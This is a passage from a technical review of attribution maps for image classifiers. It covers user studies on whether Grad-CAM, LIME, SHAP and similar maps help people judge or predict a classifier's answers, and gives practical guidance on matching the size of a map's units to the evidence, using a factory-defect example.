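Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured whether maps help people make correct decisions. Each participant saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's top label for it and the network's confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. One group got nothing else. Other groups also got one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map;
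- an extremal perturbation map, which marks the small regions that best preserve the class score;
- a salient-object map, which another program made by marking whatever stands out in the picture, without using the classifier;
- the three training images of the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the network's own features.

The main study recruited 320 participants online, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for a collection of 120 dog breeds. Each answered 30 scored questions. Before each question, every group saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random examples of it, so even the group without an explanation had something to compare the photograph with.

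| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so a map that ignored the classifier was about as useful as the two that explained it. People did significantly better with similar training images than with Grad-CAM. In one example, the network had mistaken a bee-eater for a lorikeet, and the most similar training images of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar images than with confidence alone.

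A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were adversarial images, altered almost invisibly to make the network mislabel them. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group scored lower than that on dog breeds, so people were accepting far too many wrong labels.

Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others to match their natural proportions in ImageNet. A program that accepted labels whose confidence was above a fixed threshold made the right decision 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps were right up to 88.77% of the time.

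Some of this gain may come from people accepting more labels. Participants with explanations tended to do so, except for those with salient-object maps, who rejected more. Suppose a map makes people accept an extra 10% of all labels, whether right or wrong. If the network is right 73% of the time, their accuracy rises by 4.6 percentage points. If only a third of the labels are right, it falls by 3.3 points. The map would seem helpful in one test and harmful in the other, without making anyone better at telling right labels from wrong ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because people with salient-object maps also did better than the program on the natural images.

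On natural dog photographs, the program made the right decision 81.14% of the time. People shown heatmaps did worse than that, while people shown similar training images did slightly better, at 82.88%. The people shown training images did poorly on dogs overall partly because of the adversarial images, for which the nearest examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one.

Nguyen and colleagues tried the finest maps, made with plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, in a pilot but left them out of the main study because they judged them too noisy to be useful. They also cite an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which integrated-gradient maps did not significantly improve people's guesses of age from photographs of faces. These results are only weak evidence against pixel-level maps, because Nguyen and colleagues report no figures from the pilot and the other experiment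 covers a single task.

Automatic scores were weak predictors of which maps would help people. For 150 correctly labelled photographs from each collection, Nguyen and colleagues compared how well a map matched a human-drawn box with how often people made the right decision. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for extremal perturbation and for Grad-CAM on dogs. Because every label was correct, the comparison can show whether a well-placed map helps people accept a right answer, but not whether it helps them catch a wrong one.

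Experts did not do better with heatmaps. Among 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who used similar training images were right 76.67% of the time. The groups are too small for this difference to be strong evidence.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for an answer one already has. Kim, Meister and colleagues looked for it in *HIVE* (2022) with 950 online participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. If half the predictions are correct, people judge 52.6% of them correctly on birds and 57.8% on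 ImageNet, compared with 50% by guessing.

These studies had no control group without maps. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge, so without a map they would have had nothing to judge. Their results show that people believe many wrong predictions that come with a map, but not that the map is the reason. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives better evidence that it is, because it included a group without explanations, which accepted fewer labels than most of the other groups.

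The main task in HIVE was meant to reduce the bias. Participants saw four possible predictions side by side, each with its own map. They picked the one they thought was correct and the one they thought the classifier had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on each question. Some participants saw Grad-CAM maps, and others saw maps from BagNet, a classifier designed to be easy to interpret.

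| Map and images | Found the correct class, classifier right | Found the correct class, classifier wrong | Found the classifier's choice, classifier right | Found the classifier's choice, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

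When the classifier was wrong about a bird, people with Grad-CAM maps identified the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing, but they identified the classifier's choice more than half the time. The maps carried information about the classifier but didn't reveal its mistakes. There is no strong reason to expect them to, since they come from the same network that made the mistakes.

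The BagNet results are more surprising because they show that people can struggle to read even a faithful heatmap. BagNet scores small patches of the image for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. Its heatmaps show exactly these scores, so they are faithful by construction, and finding its choice only requires picking the map with the most red. Participants managed this about half the time when BagNet was right and about a third of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps of the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

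People still wanted explanations. Across all the studies in HIVE, participants said that a classifier without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to choose it for a low-risk job such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk job such as driving. They rated their own understanding at an average of 3.8 after the task, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", and at 3.5 after seeing how they had done.

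People's preferences also didn't match their performance in the study by Prabhakaran and colleagues. Participants named objects about equally well with Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP but strongly preferred MorphoSHAP. Asking people which map they prefer is easy, but it is a poor substitute for measuring how well they can use it.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers on new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this in three experiments with 1,150 online participants in total, of whom about 240 per experiment passed the checks. Participants studied five images along with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated the whole procedure twice. Hiding the maps during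 the test matters because a map could give away the answer without teaching people anything about the classifier.

Each experiment compared groups that saw maps from one of six methods with a group that saw no maps. Another group saw maps of generally eye-catching areas, which did not depend on the classifier. Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. Asterisks mark methods that did significantly better than no map.

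| Method | Unit | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | pixel | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | pixel | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | pixel | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (average of many noisy gradient maps) | pixel | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | patch | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | cell | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
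| Eye-catching areas | – | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, the classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves. Half its answers were wrong, so being able to tell the animals apart didn't help people predict them. By the last round, people without maps correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, and people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1%. This difference is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that an attribution map can teach people how a classifier works.

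The second experiment used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants had to notice small details such as veins and leaf edges. Accuracy in the last round was 78.6% without maps and 86.3% with SmoothGrad maps.

The third experiment used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, half of which a ResNet-50 had confused. No attribution method helped participants. The experiment covers only one pair of similar animals, although Colin and colleagues treat it as a test of whether people can understand a model's failures on ImageNet.

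Granularity may explain part of this pattern, if maps work best when their units match the size of the evidence. Grad-CAM, which has large units, did best when the evidence was a large background. When the evidence was thin veins and edges, the only methods that significantly beat having no map were ones that score single pixels. But the leaf results don't establish this, because Grad-CAM's score of 1.10 was close to the best pixel methods' 1.13, and gradient times input, which also scores single pixels, had the lowest score of the six. The leaf experiment does show that gradient maps can be useful despite their noise, so dropping them after a pilot seems premature.

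Faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would help. Some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves ranked among the best on deletion scores. Colin and colleagues used the size of each map's compressed image file to measure its complexity. Simpler maps were more useful in the husky experiment, but there was no clear pattern in the leaf experiment.

### Where to look and what to look for

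Colin and colleagues think the maps didn't help people with the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. To test this, they used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the regions each method highlighted in the two classes. The more alike these regions looked, the less the maps helped, and the foxes' regions looked very alike.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data come from only three pairs of classes, and any other difference between the fox experiment and the other two could have produced the correlation. But the explanation also fits the dog breeds, where Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often covered a broad area of the body without highlighting a distinctive feature.

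An engineer can learn more about what matters in a highlighted region by editing it. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) designed LIMEcraft for this purpose. It lets a user outline an object by hand and divide it into superpixels for LIME. The user can then change the object's colour, shape or position and see how the classifier's output changes.

Hryniewska and colleagues tried it on a skin-lesion classifier with seven classes and an accuracy of 64.6%. The classifier correctly identified a photograph of a common mole with a probability of 54.79%. After they changed the mole's colour, the classifier gave 99.80% to a different benign condition. When they enlarged the mole, the top answer became melanoma. Removing the hair also made melanoma the top answer, and the probability of a mole fell to 33.54%. Hryniewska and colleagues say that removing the hair did not change the prediction drastically,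 but a change in diagnosis from a harmless mole to cancer would matter a great deal to a patient.

These edits give information that a heatmap can't, since the first one shows that colour matters and not just that the mole does. But an edited picture, like a masked one, may be unlike the pictures the classifier was trained on. The classifier's responses to the edits also don't show whether making them helps people understand it better.

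### Testing granularity on its own

None of these studies directly measures how granularity affects what people can do with a map, because none changes the size of the units while keeping the method the same. Knab and colleagues changed the shape of the regions but kept their number similar. Bhusal and colleagues used single pixels throughout and changed the classifier. Colin and colleagues changed the method, and the size of the units changed with it.

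The best evidence on decisions and predictions is also several years old and covers classifiers including ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and Inception V1. The 2026 studies described here measure preferences or ratings, except for the object-naming task by Prabhakaran and colleagues, which tests whether people can recognise part of a picture. None of these studies can confirm or overturn the older results.

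The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could explain the same classifier with LIME, using 10 superpixels for one group of participants, 50 for another and 200 for a third, then ask everyone to predict the classifier's outputs on new images without maps. They would need one task where the evidence covers a large area, such as a snowy background, and one where it is small, such as the veins of a leaf. They would also need to run LIME on many more masked images for the finer maps. Otherwise, participants might do worse because of noise in the maps rather than the size of the regions.

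## Choosing a method for a particular job

Researchers cannot yet determine by experiment which granularity is right for a given job, but several have run different methods on the same images. Their results are useful for comparing speed and repeatability but do little to show which map is right.

### Several methods on the same images

In *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, Balve and Hendrix (2024) trained a small convolutional network to label mammogram crops as normal, benign or malignant, then used three methods to explain its classifications.

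| Method | Seconds per image | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | none |
| KernelSHAP, 100 superpixels | 4.48 | small |
| LIME | 50.5 | large |

LIME took about 174 times as long as Grad-CAM and 11 times as long as KernelSHAP. The gap between LIME and KernelSHAP probably comes from the settings, because both methods' running times depend mostly on how many masked images the user asks for. Balve and Hendrix judged the variation between runs by looking at repeated maps and did not measure how closely they agreed.

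Balve and Hendrix preferred Grad-CAM because its hot areas covered the lesions and looked round for benign cases and ragged for malignant ones. But their network is unusual because its last convolutional layer has a 53 by 53 grid, so Grad-CAM had 2,809 units and was much finer than KernelSHAP. Each cell depends on only 24 by 24 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, so a single cell can't respond to the overall shape of a larger lesion. Lesions are lighter than the tissue around them, and a channel that responds to light tissue would trace their outlines whether or not the later layers used the shape. Balve and Hendrix also compared the maps by eye and acknowledge possible observer bias.

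*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification* (Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, 2022) compared LIME, RISE and SHAP on 56 mammograms, which a classifier labelled as benign or malignant with 96% accuracy. For each image, the comparison used the pixels in LIME's six highest-ranked superpixels and the same number of top pixels from each of the other two maps. On average, any two methods shared between 22% and 28% of these pixels, and all three shared 9.5%. These figures should be compared with chance, since two random selections that each cover a quarter of an image would also share about a quarter of their pixels.

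Two radiologists scored the maps of 10 images from 0 (completely different from their own opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). No map got a 3. The individual scores give these averages:

| | LIME | RISE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Second radiologist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best and suggest this is because it scores pixels instead of superpixels. But only the first radiologist preferred RISE. The second gave RISE and LIME the same average score and SHAP a higher one. RISE also doesn't truly score single pixels, because its masks hide whole patches.

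Rafferty and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the explanation methods because the classifier was so accurate. However, all three methods highlighted the empty background on the same images, usually those with an irregular breast shape, which is evidence against this. The classifier may have been using the outline of the breast, or the three methods may share an error, since all of them hide parts of the picture. Changing the background in those images and rerunning the classifier would help show which is true.

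A newer study, *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu, 2026), used a deletion test with a random control to compare Grad-CAM with four methods that use a vision transformer's attention. The transformer identifies mineral grains from two microscope photographs, one in plane-polarised and one in cross-polarised light. The five methods produced very different-looking maps of the same grain. The study didn't include LIME or SHAP, so its results don't apply to them.

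For 30 correctly classified grains, superpixels were hidden in the order each map ranked them, and the area above the resulting curve was measured, with a larger area being better. Random order scored 0.145 on the plane-polarised photographs and 0.183 on the cross-polarised ones. The procedures scored from 0.043 below random order to 0.057 above it. Every 95% confidence interval for these differences included zero after adjustment for all 41 comparisons in the analysis. For example, Grad-CAM on cross-polarised photographs beat random order by 0.048, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.117.

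Wood and colleagues rightly add that this doesn't show that the maps are no better than random order. The grains came from 29 slices of rock, and if the true advantage is 0.048, it would take about 60 slices for the interval to exclude zero even about half the time. When an engineer ranks methods by their deletion scores on a few dozen images, the ranking will often reflect noise.

### Why a preference for LIME by eye is weak evidence

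Two medical papers from 2024 reached the opposite preference to Balve and Hendrix. In *Explainability of Deep Neural Networks for Brain Tumor Detection*, Park and Kim (2024) preferred LIME for brain scans because it cuts out the important superpixels and shows them separately, while a heatmap covers the scan with colour. This is a fair criticism of how heatmaps are drawn, but software can just as easily outline the hottest part of a Grad-CAM or SHAP map, or put the map beside the scan. Park and Kim also state that they have no medical background and that medical staff still need to evaluate the maps.

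Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024), in *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, discarded SHAP and Grad-CAM before the pathologist on their team rated anything. SHAP's regions were scattered over both tissue and background, and Grad-CAM highlighted areas outside the tissue. The pathologist rated only LIME maps, so we can't conclude from the ratings that LIME was the best choice.

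The classifiers behind those maps were also poor. Their accuracy was 0.38, although nearly half the images showed one type of cancer. A program that always named that type would have done better on images in those proportions. A classifier this weak may well depend on the background, in which case a faithful map should highlight it. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues may therefore have thrown away the more accurate maps. They concede that problems with the models could have caused the problems with the maps.

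### The question comes first

A sensible way to choose a method is to consider, in order, the question, the size of the evidence, access to the model, the number of forward passes available, and the reader. The question comes first because it determines which score the map should explain, and more computation cannot fix a map that explains the wrong score.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* classifies questions in two ways. A question can be about a single class ("why husky?") or a group of classes ("why dog?"). It can also stand alone or name an alternative ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The same method can answer all of these if the user changes the score it explains. If $f_c$ is the score of class $c$, the three scores are

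$$f_{\text{husky}},\qquad \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{dogs}} f_c,\qquad f_{\text{husky}}-f_{\text{shih-tzu}}.$$

Suppose there are only two breeds, and a map has one cell on the dog's nose and one on its eyes. The nose supports both breeds equally, while the eyes support "husky" and count against "shih-tzu".

| Question | Nose | Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 2 | 3 |
| Why shih-tzu? | 2 | −1 |
| Why dog? | 4 | 2 |
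| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | 0 | 4 |

All four rows are correct, but someone who uses the ordinary husky map to find out why the classifier chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" will give the nose two fifths of the credit, even though it made no difference to that choice. Grad-CAM maps can be added and subtracted in this way if the user keeps the negative values. Shapley values of raw scores can be too, because they are linear.

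The framework comes with four tests. Each blacks out the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of the pixels and tracks class probabilities:

- Class against class: hide the evidence for a rival class and measure how far the predicted class leads it.
- Class against its group: measure how far the class falls and its relatives rise.
- Group alone: measure how far the classes in the group fall on average.
- Group against group: measure how far one group falls and the other rises.

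These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Method | Class against class | Class against group | Group alone | Group against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP (gradient version) | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

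The top-ranked method averages gradients along paths through several layers of the network as well as through the image. It came first on all four tests with every network and dataset, but three of the framework's four creators also helped develop the method.

The methods rank in the same order in every column. This suggests that a user with a new question needs to change the score being explained but can keep the same method.

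The higher group scores in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* don't support its further conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The group test averages the fall in probability over at least five classes. Their probabilities add up to no more than 1, so the average fall can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. Scores around 46 must therefore be on some other scale.

The class-against-class test doesn't subtract the predicted class's initial lead. A map that ranks blank background first can therefore score well, because it leaves that lead intact.

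### Size of the evidence, access, budget and reader

Once the question is settled, the units should be about as large as the smallest piece of evidence that could matter. Engineers often know this size in advance, for example when the evidence is a scratch, a cell nucleus or a printed code. If they don't, they can start with large units and halve them until the conclusion stops changing.

Sometimes the right unit is an entire picture. Wood and colleagues replaced each of the two photographs of a grain with its average colour and measured how far the probability of the correct mineral fell. Over 706 correctly classified grains, it fell by 0.419 without the cross-polarised photograph and by 0.281 without the plane-polarised one. This two-unit map showed which photograph the classifier relied on more, which none of the five detailed maps could settle. For the three quartz categories, the probability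 fell slightly more without the plane-polarised photograph, which is surprising because geologists use cross-polarised light to recognise quartz made of several crystals. Wood and colleagues had only averages for each category, so they couldn't calculate confidence intervals for these differences.

The choice of method depends on how much access the user has to the model. Grad-CAM, expected gradients and extremal perturbation all need gradients. If the classifier is available only through an online service that returns scores, the user can choose among occlusion, LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP, which work by masking parts of the image. These methods are much harder to use if the service returns only a label, because most masked images will get the same label and so provide little information.

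Users who can inspect the network should check whether it ends in several fully connected layers, as the mammography network of Balve and Hendrix does, because Grad-CAM can then show false hot spots. Running HiResCAM as well takes very little extra computation, and a large difference between the two maps suggests that Grad-CAM's hot spots may be false.

At the speeds in the mammography comparison, explaining 10,000 images would take about 48 minutes with Grad-CAM and nearly six days with LIME, so it makes sense to run a fast method on every image and a slow one on the few that need investigation. Methods that use random masks also need time for a second run with a different seed. If the top regions change between runs, using larger units is a better remedy than picking the map that looks more convincing.

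The reader's needs come last because they should affect how much of the result to show and how to draw it, but not what the method measures. Some needs cannot be met by any attribution map. The radiologists who worked with Rafferty and colleagues complained that the maps did not account for the shape, margins or density of a mass, and smaller units would not have fixed that.

### A 12-pixel defect in a 1,024-pixel image

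Suppose a factory photographs metal parts at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a network flags one as defective because of a pit 12 pixels wide. The network's last layer has cells 32 pixels wide, so its grid is 32 by 32.

Grad-CAM can show which cell, or few neighbouring cells, raised the "defective" score. The pit covers at most 14% of a cell, and about 57% of the time it will cross a border between cells. If one cell is positive and its neighbours are zero, bilinear enlargement produces a blurred spot that stays above half its peak over about 630 pixels, more than four times the area of the pit. The spot would have the same size and shape if the defect were a long, thin scratch within that cell. Grad-CAM therefore can't show the defect's outline, or whether the network responded to the pit or to a speck of dust 10 pixels away.

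Occlusion can do better. With 16-pixel patches side by side, it takes

$$1+\left(\frac{1024}{16}\right)^2=4{,}097$$

forward passes. This seems fine enough for a 12-pixel pit, but the patches will cut the pit into two or four pieces about 90% of the time. Hiding one piece may leave enough of the pit visible for the network to recognise it, and then the map is blank where the defect is.

A patch of width $w$ always covers a defect of width $e$ completely at some position if it moves at most $w-e+1$ pixels at a time. To cover the pit, a 16-pixel patch has to move in steps of 5 pixels or less, which takes more than 40,000 passes. A 32-pixel patch can cover it with steps of 16 pixels, which takes only $1+63^2=3{,}970$ passes, but it locates the pit less exactly.

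A hierarchical search such as Wavelet Find-and-Refine is much cheaper for a single defect. It starts with 16 squares of 256 pixels and reaches 16-pixel squares after four halvings. If it divides no more than four squares at each level, it takes at most

$$17+4\times4\times4=81$$

passes, or 208 with its 127 random masks. Even if the last cuts split the pit and hiding a piece no longer changes the score, the search has still narrowed the location to the last square that did.

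The search is the better choice when there are only a few defects, each of them affects the score, and the fill looks like an undamaged part. It is a poor choice in three situations:

- The evidence is spread over the whole part, as with general corrosion. Dividing every square down to 16 pixels takes 5,457 passes, more than ordinary occlusion.
- The fill itself looks like damage. A grey square 256 pixels wide could raise the "defective" score, so small patches are safer.
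- The part has two pits, and either is enough for the label, so both the search and ordinary occlusion can miss them.

If the factory has a photograph of a perfect part in the same position, an engineer can look for such duplicates by pasting each of the 16 large squares from the suspect photograph separately into the perfect one and running the network each time. A square that contains a pit should raise the score on its own, even though removing it from the original changed nothing. This takes 17 passes, including one for the unaltered perfect photograph.

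The first grid can also cause problems, because it cuts through a randomly placed 12-pixel pit about 6% of the time. If the search finds nothing in a part that the network classifies as defective, it is worth shifting the grid by half a square and trying again.

### Different maps for the operator and the engineer

An operator on the production line has to decide within seconds where to look. The coarse Grad-CAM map suits this job if the software doesn't make it look more precise than it is. A plain box around the hottest cell and its eight neighbours, 96 pixels on each side, shows the operator which area to inspect without suggesting the defect's outline. The software should show the box beside the photograph or as a thin frame, so that it doesn't cover the defect.

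Before anyone relies on the box, the factory should check three things:

1. How often does the box contain the defect on parts with known defects? The set should include parts that the network got wrong, and the result should clearly beat a box that always sits in the middle of the part.
2. What happens on good parts? Software usually rescales each map, so even a perfect part can get a bright red spot. The program should therefore show a box only when the "defective" score is high.
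3. Do operators make fewer mistakes with the box than without it? Maps can make people accept more wrong answers, so the trial has to include parts that the network labelled wrongly.

An engineer who wants to know what the network responds to needs the finer map from the search or from occlusion, including its negative values. The engineer should repeat the analysis with another fill, because if a region matters only when the fill is black, the network may be reacting to the black. If the method uses random masks, the engineer should also rerun it with a new seed. A deletion test that compares the map's ranking with a random order, on enough images to give a useful confidence interval, then shows whether the ranking is any good. Randomising the network's weights is worth doing once for each new program, mainly to catch maps that just trace edges.

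The engineer can then edit the photograph. Painting out the pit should lower the score, and pasting the same pit into a photograph of a perfect part should raise it. If the pasted pit raises the score only near a weld, the score also depends on the pit's surroundings, which this test shows more clearly than any heatmap would.

The operator's box and the engineer's map should mark the same location. If the box often misses the area the map highlights, the engineer should find out why before operators start using the box.

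### Common mistakes and how they show themselves

Most mistakes in reading a map leave a sign that a cheap test can reveal.

| Mistake | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Reading an enlarged coarse map as a precise outline | The spot keeps its shape when the defect changes shape. Drawing the map without smoothing reveals a few square blocks. |
| Reading the edge of a superpixel as the edge of the evidence | The sharp outline disappears when the user explains the same image with a plain grid. |
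| Explaining one class when the question is about two | The maps for both classes highlight the same place, and subtracting one from the other leaves little there. |
| Using too many units for the number of masked images | The top regions change with the random seed. |
| Using a fill that the network reacts to | The ranking changes with another fill, or hiding plain background moves the score a lot. |
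| Taking one hot spot for all the evidence | The score stays high after the user covers the spot. |
| Comparing colours between maps | A good part looks as red as a defective one, because the software has rescaled each map separately. |
| Choosing the map that best matches the object | A map that ignores the network, such as one that marks whatever is brightest, matches the object just as well. |
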